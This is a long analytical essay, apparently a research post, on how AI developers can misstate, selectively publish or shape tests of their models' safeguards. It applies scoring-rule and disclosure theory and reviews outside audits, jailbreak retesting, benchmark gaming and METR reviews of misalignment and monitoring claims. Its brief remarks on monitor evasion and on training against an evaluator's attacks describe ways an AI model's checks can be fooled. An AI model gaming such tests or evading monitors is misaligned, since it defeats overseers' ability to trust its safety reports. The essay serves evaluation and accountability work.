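Below that ceiling, readers who know *a* and *k* can subtract 0.10 to recover the developer's actual confidence. The developer will keep exaggerating even though this doesn't deceive them. If it honestly stated 0.80, they would read the figure as 0.70, and it would lose $20,000 in profit to save $10,000 in score.

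Comparing companies is harder for buyers because *a* varies between them. A company with a true rate of 0.80 and the sales figures above states 0.90. A competitor with a true rate of 0.85 but only $40,000 at stake in sales states 0.87. A buyer who trusts these figures chooses the weaker safeguard. Boutilier's remedy would be to charge each company a levy equal to its profit from the statement, here $2,000 for each percentage point, but the evaluator would again need to know *a* for each company.

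### Developers in a ranking

Ranking developers by stated hold rate would give all of them a reason to state 1.00. Ranking them by forecast accuracy under a proper scoring rule seems safer, but it could still distort what they state, because a developer that wants to come first cares about having the highest score rather than a high average score.

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give an example in which two forecasters predict one event. One puts its probability at 0.8 and the other at 0.9. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event doesn't happen, which by her own estimate has a probability of 0.2. If she states anything above 0.9 instead, she wins if the event happens, and her chance rises to 0.8.

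Developers that forecast how well their own safeguards will hold have a similar incentive. Suppose two developers' safeguards hold with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.90, each is tested once, and the developer whose forecast gets the better quadratic score wins. If the second developer honestly states 0.90, the first wins 10% of the time by honestly stating 0.80 and 80% of the time by stating 0.95.

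Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analysed forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. These forecasters typically exaggerate their stated probabilities towards zero or one, and a reader who understands the contest can partly correct for the exaggeration. *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (2026) finds strategic misreporting even when all the forecasters hold the same belief and know that they do.

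Real contestants do this too. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. He modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. AI companies already compete for places on public leaderboards and have far more resources for this kind of calculation.

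Changing the scoring formula can't fully solve the problem. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without a random element can guarantee that honesty is strictly better than every other report. Given its rivals' statements, a developer that faces one trial can be in only four positions: it wins whatever happens, wins only if the safeguard holds, wins only if it breaks, or never wins. Because the developer can state infinitely many hold rates, many different statements must lead to the same position, and it then has no particular reason to choose the true one.

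Their solution is a lottery. With *n* forecasters, each one's chance of winning the prize is

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others),

where the scores come from a proper rule and lie between zero and one. A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so the best she can do is raise her own expected score by telling the truth. In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, the first forecaster gives herself a 50.5% chance if she is honest and a 49.4% chance if she states 0.95.

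The drawback of rewarding honesty this way is that luck mostly decides the winner. If the probability really is 0.9, as the second forecaster believes, she wins only 50.5% of the time. With ten contestants, even a perfect forecaster has at most a 20% chance of winning. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for two forecasters and one event, no contest in a broad class that rewards honest forecasts picks the better forecaster more often.

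In a second version, each event has its own lottery, and the forecaster who wins the most lotteries gets the prize. As the number of events grows, the chance of picking the best forecaster approaches certainty, but it may do so slowly. If the better of two forecasters has a 50.5% chance of winning each lottery, it takes about 27,000 events to give that forecaster a 95% chance of winning the prize. This version also assumes that forecasters can't learn anything about one event from the result of another. Attack trials often violate that assumption, because a jailbreak that works once may work on many similar requests.

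*WOMAC* (2025) proves that honesty can be an equilibrium in another type of contest, meaning that nobody gains by lying if the others are honest. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the experts' predictions scatter symmetrically around the truth. Predictions from developers who tend to be optimistic about their own safeguards wouldn't.

### Models that nobody attacks in use

Boutilier assumes that the decision maker sees the outcome regardless of the decision. This is reasonable if the developer forecasts the results of red-team trials held before the decision. But a forecast about attacks by real users may go unscored, because the model will have no real users if the evaluator refuses to release it.

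The missing outcomes can distort a developer's statements even if it doesn't care which decision follows. Suppose it submits two versions of a safeguard, with true hold rates of 0.60 and 0.10. The evaluator approves the version with the higher stated rate and uses the quadratic score to grade the developer's statement against how that version performs in use. If the developer states both rates honestly, the evaluator approves the better version and the developer scores 0.76 on average. If it states 0.05 for the better version and 0.10 for the worse one, the evaluator approves the worse version and the developer averages 0.91, because that version's failures are more predictable.

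Othman and Sandholm identified this problem in 2010. Chen and Kash (2011), in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, report that Othman and Sandholm proved no scoring rule can be strictly proper if the decision follows from the forecasts without any randomness. Othman and Sandholm also found a rule that comes close, which is, apart from a constant, the quadratic rule plus the same bonus that discourages sabotage, 1 whenever the safeguard holds. In the example, the developer now expects 1.36 from the better version and 1.01 from the worse one, so it wants the better version approved and states that version's rate correctly. It can still state any rate below 0.60 for the rejected version without lowering its expected score. The evaluator makes the right choice but can't trust the rate stated for the rejected version, which matters if it wants to know how far a refused model fell short.

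The evaluator generally has to give every option some chance of being chosen to get honest figures for all of them, and then divide the score by that chance. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question the assistant never marks, but they have reason to work on every question if any might be marked and the rarely marked ones count for more. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, add that forecasters don't need to know the exact chances, as long as they trust that none is zero.

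Applying the method literally to AI would be reckless. An evaluator might release 1% of the models it would otherwise refuse and multiply their scores by 100. A $100,000 stake would become $10 million, and the public would occasionally get a model whose safeguards the evaluator believed were inadequate.

A better approach is to attack refused models in a closed environment. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists such substitute outcomes among the known fixes, along with random decisions, compensation rules and joint scores for several forecasters. The evaluator could choose one refused model in five at random for a full red-team campaign and multiply the score for the developer's forecast by five. The developer would then have a reason to forecast the campaign's result honestly, but this scoring would not make the campaign a better predictor of attacks by criminals.

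### Reputation, repeated testing and liability

A developer that exaggerates may later lose trust, face tougher tests or be sued, and these could hurt it much more than losing any scoring stake. Suppose the evaluator runs 100 independent trials after the release and publicly reports an exaggeration if a developer that stated 0.90 has 16 or more breaks. An honest developer has about a 4% chance of being reported through bad luck, while one with a true rate of 0.80 has an 87% chance of being reported. Lost reputation would deter the exaggerating developer if the loss were worth more than about 1.2*V, compared with the quadratic stake of 100*V.

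This is a strong reply to the worry about large exaggerations but a weaker one for small exaggerations. A developer with a true rate of 0.89 has only about an 8% chance of failing the same test, so its reputation would have to be worth more than about 12*V* to deter it. The deterrent also depends on running many trials. With ten trials and a limit of three breaks, the evaluator would catch the developer at 0.80 only 32% of the time and would wrongly accuse 7% of honest developers. An evaluator that can run 100 trials before the release could use the measured rate to decide instead. Declarations are therefore most useful when there are few trials, but exaggeration is also hardest to detect then.

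A forecaster who expects to be consulted again may misreport today to gain influence later. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) solved the open problem of designing a system that learns which experts to trust while keeping such forward-looking experts honest. It builds on the lotteries of Witkowski and colleagues. The experts in that setting compete for standing as forecasters, but a developer might accept a lasting loss of credibility to get one very valuable release, particularly if it expects its next model to need new safeguards and a fresh assessment anyway.

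Legal penalties can deter false statements even from a developer who doesn't care about being trusted, but they have to be large. If a false statement secures a release worth $10 million, a single fine at the $1 million maximum in California's SB 53 wouldn't deter it, even if the developer were certain to pay.

Liability for the harm itself can be much greater, and it gives the developer a stake in the decision turning out well. Chen and colleagues show that a decision maker can get an honest recommendation from one expert, without randomizing, by paying the expert more when the outcome is better for the decision maker. Their expert has no preference among the actions, but a developer wants the release, so liability would have to make the expected cost of a bad release exceed *V*. That is plausible for ordinary fraud or data theft, if victims can trace their losses to a failed safeguard.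 A catastrophe could do more damage than the company could pay for, and the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't give it a reason to weigh the losses beyond what it owns.

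## What can an outsider infer from what a developer leaves out?

If outsiders always assume the worst when a developer leaves a domain such as agent hijacking out of its tests, the developer gains nothing by omitting a weak domain, and it hardly matters who chooses the scope. Economists worked out this argument in 1981, and it is the best case for letting developers decide what to publish. It holds only if outsiders know the developer has a result, publishing costs nothing, outsiders can check what the developer publishes, and they are suspicious enough.

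### Why silence might not help a weak developer

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100 each. The seller can't lie about the number of apples but may say as little as they like. A buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. For the same reason, a buyer who sees "at least six" should conclude that the box holds exactly six.

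The same reasoning applies to safeguards. Suppose developers with hold rates of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50 against agent hijacking are equally common, and each wants readers to think its rate is as high as possible. If nobody published, readers would expect the average of 0.75, so the developer at 0.95 would publish. Readers would then expect an average of 0.65 from the other two, so the developer at 0.80 would publish as well. Readers would then know that any developer that still hasn't published has a hold rate of 0.50. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

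It would also remove the benefit of the omission in the three-domain example. The developer that leaves out agent hijacking publishes an average of 0.875, but a reader who fills the gap with 0.50 gets the true average of 0.75. A reader who thinks the missing safeguard might be useless, and fills the gap with zero, gets 0.58, which is worse for the developer than the 0.75 it would have reported by publishing all three results.

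Grossman's buyers deal with the seller only once and need to consider only its incentives, which makes the argument attractive for AI models that have no track record. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything relevant.

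Milgrom also points out that this assumes the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", as well as each fact in the report. For AI safeguards, a reader would need to know about every test the company ran and which domains it could have tested. Someone who has never heard of agent hijacking won't notice that a report leaves it out.

### When publishing is costly

Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the theory in 1983. Smith explains in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that, with this cost, a company publishes its result only if it beats what readers would infer from silence by more than the cost.

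Suppose each percentage point of perceived hold rate is worth $2,000 to a developer, and publishing a result costs $36,000. If readers assume a silent developer has a hold rate of 0.50, the developer at 0.80 gains 30 points by publishing, worth $60,000, so it publishes. But if readers expect that developer to stay silent too, they assume a rate of 0.65 for silent developers. Publishing then gains it only 15 points, worth $30,000, so it stays silent. Readers are right in both cases. Smith shows that companies prefer the outcome with less disclosure. In this example, the weakest developer looks better, the middle one saves more than it loses, and the strongest publishes either way.

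Liu-Watts estimated the costs of disclosure from companies' forecasts of their own earnings. About two in ten of the companies that made at least one forecast had a positive cost, and the median among those was about 2% of assets, which is a large sum. There was some evidence that the cost reflected information useful to competitors. For most companies, however, the method found no cost that would explain their silence.

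The main drawback of publishing results on AI safeguards is probably that it helps attackers. Criminals who see a hold rate of 0.50 know which product to try. However, if publishing hurts only developers with weak safeguards, unravelling still happens, because strong developers still publish and readers can infer that the silent ones are weak. Silence becomes ambiguous when publishing would hurt strong developers too. Publishing details of a successful attack or of how a filter works could hurt them, since both attackers and competitors could use the information. A developer can often withhold those details and still publish the hold rate, so security is a better reason for leaving out methods than for leaving out results.

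### When readers don't know whether there is a result

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price without affecting its future earnings. In his model, some managers have no information and can't prove it, so managers with bad news can stay silent and pass as uninformed.

Suppose 40% of developers truly have no hijacking result, regardless of how good their safeguards are. Of 100 developers, 40 are silent because they have nothing to report, and their true rates average 0.75. Another 20 have a result of 0.50 and hide it. Readers should therefore take silence to mean

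(40 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.50) / 60 = 0.67.

The developers at 0.80 still publish, but those at 0.50 gain 0.17 by hiding their results. As a result, readers credit untested developers with less than the 0.75 they would give them if those developers could prove that they had no result.

| Developers with no result | How readers interpret silence | Gain from hiding a rate of 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 |
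| 10% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 0.73 | 0.23 |

In this model, developers with above-average results always publish them, no matter how many other developers are untested. The missing results are the bad ones, which an evaluator looking for flaws most needs to see.

An outsider therefore has reason to read silence more harshly when the developer probably knows how well its safeguards work. Smith recommends Dye's model for cases such as drug trials, where outsiders may not know whether results have arrived, but doubts that it fits earnings, because a company must know something about its own earnings. It is similarly implausible that a developer that uses hundreds of thousands of GPU hours to attack its own model has no idea how well its safeguards work. A start-up might have no idea, and so might a large company when a new kind of attack has just appeared.

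Withholding results for security reasons can have the same effect as not having any. Suppose every developer has tested its safeguards, but 40% have a security policy of never publishing results, good or bad. The arithmetic is unchanged, so readers should again estimate 0.67 for a silent developer. Weak developers gain even more if the more careful developers are also more secretive. For example, if 60% of developers at 0.95, 40% of those at 0.80 and 20% of those at 0.50 have such a policy, the estimate rises to about 0.70. When strong developers stay silent for honest reasons, weak ones can more easily claim the same reasons.

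Readers can infer more from a developer's silence if they know whether a test took place. Dye shows in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that companies withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether a company has information. In the 40% example, suppose half of all readers know which developers have a result. Those readers interpret a tested developer's silence as 0.50, while the rest still interpret it as 0.67, so the developer gains half as much from hiding its result. Disclosing that a test took place usually helps attackers much less than publishing its details, so requiring developers to list their tests is easier to defend than requiring them to publish everything.

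Compulsory publication also weakens the incentive to test if testing remains voluntary. A developer that doesn't know its own rate and can hide a bad result expects readers to credit it with (0.95 + 0.80 + 0.67)/3, or about 0.81, if it tests, compared with 0.67 if it stays silent. If it had to publish whatever it found, and readers could see whether it had tested, it would expect 0.75 either way. It might still test to find flaws, but testing would no longer improve its expected reputation.

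### When nobody can check the claim

Unravelling requires statements that outsiders can verify. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check, with a doctor's boast, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world". A hold rate is more like the weight if the developer specifies the attackers, their budget and the judge. A claim of "robust safeguards" is more like the boast, so readers learn little from whether a developer makes or omits it.

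Grossman's substitute is a warranty against something buyers can observe later. A car's build quality may be hard to describe, but its owner will notice a breakdown. A seller that offers less than full coverage reveals that it expects breakdowns.

Suppose a hijacked agent would cost a customer $100,000, and the usual contract covers the full loss. A developer's hold rate is the chance that its agent isn't hijacked during the contract. One developer offers to take $10,000 off the price if the customer accepts cover of only $60,000. The $40,000 cut in cover saves the developer an average of $2,000 if its hold rate is 0.95, $8,000 if it is 0.80 and $20,000 if it is 0.50. Only the weakest developer, with a hold rate of 0.50, would save more than the $10,000 discount, so the customer should refuse the offer.

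The basic model of warranties assumes that the customer can't affect the chance of a breakdown and that both sides can see when one happens. Both assumptions often fail for AI agents. Customers may carelessly give an agent access to their files, and a theft may go unnoticed for months. Warranties are also poorly suited to biological misuse, since most victims wouldn't be customers. They could work for visible losses such as fraudulent payments, where the developer and customer can agree in advance on what counts as a hijack.

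### Readers who are not suspicious enough

Even when silence is clear evidence of weakness, readers may not treat it that way. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory. A sender saw a secret number from one to five and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. If everyone reasoned as Grossman's buyers do, senders would reveal every number above one and receivers would respond to silence by guessing one.

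Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Receivers who didn't get repeated feedback often weren't suspicious enough when a sender said nothing. The senders' silence seems to have been deliberate, because how much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to respond. On average, those expectations were accurate.

Lack of feedback is a serious problem for readers of AI safety reports, who seldom learn what an unpublished result was. Suppose every developer has a result and publishing is free, but half of all readers assume an unpublished result is the average, 0.75, and the rest assume it is 0.50. A developer who scored 0.50 and stays silent is then credited with about 0.63 on average. Professional evaluators should be harder to fool than laboratory volunteers, but many customers are not professionals.

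Shoppers seem to make the same mistake. *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (Mathios, 2000) used supermarket sales data to study salad dressing before and after a US law made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, low-fat dressings carried labels voluntarily, while the unlabelled ones varied widely in fat. After the law, the fattiest dressings lost sales. If shoppers had already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles, the labels should not have reduced those sales. Printing a label is cheap and manufacturers know what is in their dressing, so neither cost nor missing information explains well why some dressings had no label before the law.

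But companies do sometimes publish bad news. Smith cites work by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that the standard models can't explain how often managers forecast poor results. Managers may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits over late disclosure. AI developers may have similar motives, as Anthropic's detailed hijacking results for Claude Opus 4.8 suggest. When a company that habitually publishes bad results leaves something out, it is more likely to have an honest reason than a company that publishes only good results and makes the same omission.

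### Choosing the test instead of hiding the result

A developer can also influence readers without hiding anything, by choosing what the test can reveal. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies someone who designs a test and must publish the result, and whose reader fully understands the design. Its example is a prosecutor choosing how to investigate a defendant, but the same numbers fit a developer testing a safeguard.

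Suppose 30% of safeguards are strong and 70% are weak, and the developer doesn't know which kind it has. The evaluator approves a safeguard if it is at least as likely to be strong as weak. With a perfect test, the evaluator would approve 30% of safeguards. The test that gets the developer the most approvals passes every strong safeguard and three in seven weak ones. Out of 100 safeguards, 30 strong and 30 weak ones pass, so a safeguard that passes is equally likely to be strong or weak. The evaluator therefore approves all 60, even though it knows how lenient the test is.

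The developer can partly achieve this by choosing the number of attack attempts. In a hypothetical test, strong safeguards hold in 95% of independent attempts, weak ones hold in 50%, and a safeguard passes only if it survives every attempt.

| Attempts | Chance of passing | Share of passes that are weak | Decision after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 55% | Refuse |
| 2 | 45% | 39% | Approve |
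| 3 | 34% | 25% | Approve |
| 10 | 18% | 0.4% | Approve |

The developer chooses two attempts, the easiest test that the evaluator will accept. With ten attempts, almost no weak safeguards would pass, but 40% of the strong ones would fail. An evaluator that cares mainly about rejecting weak safeguards should set the number itself or demand stronger evidence. If it required a 90% probability that the safeguard is strong, the developer could win approval at most a third of the time, even with its ideal test.

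Treating silence as a bad sign doesn't help the evaluator here, because the developer publishes everything and knows no more than the evaluator when it designs the test. If the developer already knows its hold rate, the evaluator can again learn something from its choice of test. Moving from two attempts to three lowers a strong developer's chance of passing from 90% to 86%, but halves a weak one's, from 25% to 12.5%. A strong developer can therefore set itself apart by asking for the harder test, and an evaluator has reason to be suspicious of a developer that insists on the easier test.

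### Choosing which results to show

Developers often run more tests than they publish. In another version of Milgrom's model, the salesman has several independent observations but the buyer can take in only a few. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one shown. The buyer avoids being fooled only because he knows how many observations the salesman had.

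A selected result can even be better evidence than a random one if the reader knows about the selection. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that selection can help or harm the reader, depending on how the results vary, and that it helps when they follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. For example, the best of ten 100-trial tests overstates a hold rate of 0.80 by about 0.06 on average, but its standard deviation is about 0.023, compared with 0.04 for a single test. A reader who knows the result is the best of ten can subtract 0.06 and get a more precise estimate than one random test would give. The average of all ten tests would be more precise still, with a standard deviation of about 0.013.

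If the reader doesn't know whether the developer ran one test or ten, the right correction could be anything from zero to 0.06. The developer knows how many it ran, and a log of every test would let an evaluator check.

Selective reporting misleads readers more when each result is a single attack trial. A developer that runs ten trials and shows the best one can report "held" 99.9% of the time even if the safeguard's true hold rate is 0.50, so readers learn almost nothing from the result. If the red team chooses which trial to show, it will report a break whenever there was one. A report of "held" then means the safeguard survived all ten attacks, which makes the reported trial far more informative.

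## How far do AI developers' reported results hold up under outside scrutiny?

Outsiders who check AI developers' published results have often found them incomplete and sometimes misleading, but have seldom accused a developer of inventing a number. The clearest example of developers deliberately selecting results comes from a popularity ranking. In safety documents, such selection is harder to distinguish from weak testing and careless reporting.

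### Testing in private and publishing the best score

Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that the press and the AI industry follow closely. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the site let a few companies test many unreleased versions of their models in private and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in a single month before it released Llama 4.

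Picking the best of many scores inflates the result, as probability theory predicts. Singh and colleagues confirmed this in simulations and by entering their own private model versions in the public ranking. They also found no guarantee that the ranked version was the one customers could use.

Companies that test often also learn what the test is like. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) received about 30% combined. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A developer that can practice against an evaluator's attacks might likewise raise its model's hold rate without making the model any safer against other attacks.

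Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena. They disclose this and say they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to be getting too few contests. The Arena's operators disputed the paper, arguing that it isn't unfair for one company to submit more models than another. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as trying out a model before release. They object to letting companies withdraw poor scores, which is deliberate selection whatever the motive. The Arena's results give a reason to expect selection in safety testing too, but because the Arena measures which answers people like, they don't provide an estimate of how much selection inflates hold rates.

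### Safety commitments that change without notice

A company can also revise what it has promised to test. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of AI developers' safety frameworks. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how firmly it bound the company, so removing one harm from a list of harms to test for would count. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn about it.

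The companies clearly identified 36% of the material changes in the revisions. For another 34%, they mentioned the subject without saying what had changed, and they didn't mention the remaining 30% at all.

Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Companies failed to identify 70% of the weakenings clearly, compared with 52% of the strengthenings, and weakenings fared worse in seven of the eight revisions where Zhu could compare the two. One explanation Zhu considers is that, in a large organisation, the person who writes the list of changes may not know everything that colleagues altered, but this doesn't explain why the gaps would favour the company. The other is that organisations may present themselves as stricter than they are, which would produce the pattern Zhu found. The pattern isn't proof of intent, because a writer can easily overlook a sentence that disappeared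 in a rewrite.

The coding is also open to question. One of Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first pass, and the sample included Anthropic's own frameworks. Zhu reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually, but no second person coded them independently. Repeated runs of the same model mostly agreed, which is evidence of consistency more than of accuracy. Zhu's review changed 60 codes, 46 of them from "silent" to "partially announced", which lowered the estimate of complete silence.

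Companies can largely solve this problem by publishing a *redline*, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic has done so for each revision of its main safety policy since version 2.2. Zhu traced one of these revisions in full and found five material changes. The redline marked all five, while Anthropic's other notes clearly identified only three. xAI published no account of its four revisions.

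### What model reports leave out

Even a company that keeps its commitments may describe its tests too vaguely for outsiders to judge them. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and seven by none. For any single test, the Gemini report at least partly met no more than 5 of the 19 applicable criteria, and the Opus 4 report no more than 11 of 23.

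None of the three companies stated concretely what result would have changed its conclusion about the model's abilities. A developer that leaves this out can interpret almost any score as reassuring.

Some omissions made a model look less dangerous. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had answered a harder version of one of the tests. Both other companies had included expert scores for that test, so Google could have done the same. Its reasons for leaving them out are unknown.

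In OpenAI's case, the test format hid an improvement. OpenAI tested o3 on virology troubleshooting using multiple-choice questions with one correct answer each, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio, which created the test, later used its harder recommended format, in which a model must find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Scores on the easier version had probably reached their ceiling. SecureBio published its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI seems to have used a weak test rather than deliberately hidden progress.

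Reed and colleagues picked these reports because they were among the most detailed, and the companies had written them before STREAM existed. Two analysts scored most tests separately, and the companies could comment before the scores became final. So the gaps are probably real, but the study can't show why each company left information out.

Documentation is patchier among open-weight models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Almost all had a *model card*, a document describing the model, and 75% of them included specific safety information. But this was often a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, with no account of how anyone had tested it. The most popular models were no better documented than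 the rest, so user demand doesn't seem to push developers to explain their tests.

### Results with and without safeguards

A model can also have a high hold rate because it doesn't know enough to be dangerous. Suppose testers try 100 dangerous tasks on a model with its safeguards on and get useful help with five, which gives a hold rate of 0.95. If the model would have helped with all 100 without safeguards, they stopped 95% of what it could do, but if it would have helped with only ten, they stopped half. In the second case, a more capable successor with safeguards no better than these might have a hold rate of only 0.50.

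Readers can distinguish these cases only if the developer publishes both pre- and post-mitigation results. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) surveyed companies' public reports and found that they rarely included both.

| Company and models | Results without safeguards | Results with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
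| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, with a "low-refusal" version | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 (biological and similar risks) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba, Qwen2 | No | A brief test |
| DeepSeek, V3 | No | No |

These models are now old, and the table describes how companies reported results in early 2025. Companies didn't consistently pick the more flattering figure. Anthropic published the more worrying of the two results, the one without safeguards, but it didn't define "low-refusal", so readers couldn't tell how often that version still declined to answer. Bowen and colleagues found that outside evaluators mostly tested the versions with safeguards, possibly because companies hadn't given them access to any others.

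### What METR found at Anthropic

An outside review of Anthropic's claims about risk raised the same question of whether a system is safe because of its safeguards or because of its limited abilities. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models as low. A model is misaligned when it acts on aims that its developer didn't intend.

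METR, the non-profit evaluator, reviewed that claim in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

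The reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good security reason to withhold them, since an example of a monitoring failure could help someone evade the monitor. But a reader who saw only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

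Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, the company redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter the conclusions. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a detailed reply. After METR reviewed a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic said it largely agreed but did not endorse every concern.

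METR had reached a similar verdict on an earlier report. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating AI research. METR agreed, but only because of evidence that emerged after the report, and would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. On both occasions, the company's rating was plausible but its argument didn't establish it. An evaluator that checked only whether the rating seemed right would have missed the weakness in the argument.

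METR looked again at automated research in November, this time with much more access. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in private. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to two.

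Whether a model has crossed a threshold matters when a company has promised to act at that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of this outside scrutiny on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that hidden results exist,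 which helps them interpret the company's silence. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders who can't see that evidence can't offer their own.

The number of redactions is a poor measure of a company's candour. Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, for which METR had seen little beyond the risk report, but it redacted a great deal in November, after showing METR much more.

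Many outside evaluations are shallower than either of these. When METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research before its release, it relied mainly on benchmark scores, questionnaire answers and an interview with one employee, all supplied by Anthropic. The scores covered 212 benchmarks. METR also ran a few of its own tests over ten business days. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. An evaluator working like this would have little chance of noticing if a developer had chosen its benchmarks or settings to make the model look good.

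### Retesting on someone else's terms

In 2025, researchers retested 12 published defences with stronger attacks and broke most of them, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The most likely explanation is weak testing, since a designer can easily miss attacks that nobody has tried yet. CAISI and UK AISI found the same problem when their new attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked far better than existing ones.

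An independent test can also apply the same conditions to every system. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight systems 264 harmful requests in eleven categories, first directly and then disguised with known jailbreak methods. They chose the requests and attacks themselves and kept the attacks secret, so developers could not train their models against them. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% for direct requests to 18.7% for disguised ones.

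The systems behind that average differed widely. Among the three smaller ones, the share rose by about 21 percentage points. If every system counts equally, the average change for the five larger ones must have been close to zero, and three of them gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Someone who tested only the larger systems could truthfully report that jailbreaks made almost no difference. The contrast is tentative because it rests on only eight systems. Maple and colleagues also warn that their automated judges tended to mark safe responses as unsafe, so even an evaluator with nothing to gain from the results can report wrong figures.

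None of these studies compares the same safeguards under the developer's terms and an evaluator's, with the terms assigned at random, so nobody knows how much a developer's control over a test raises the reported hold rate. When retesters break a defence that its designers thought was strong, the designers may have chosen easy conditions, attacks may have improved since, or the retesters may have picked a defence they expected to break. Developers that invite reviewers may also differ from those that don't.

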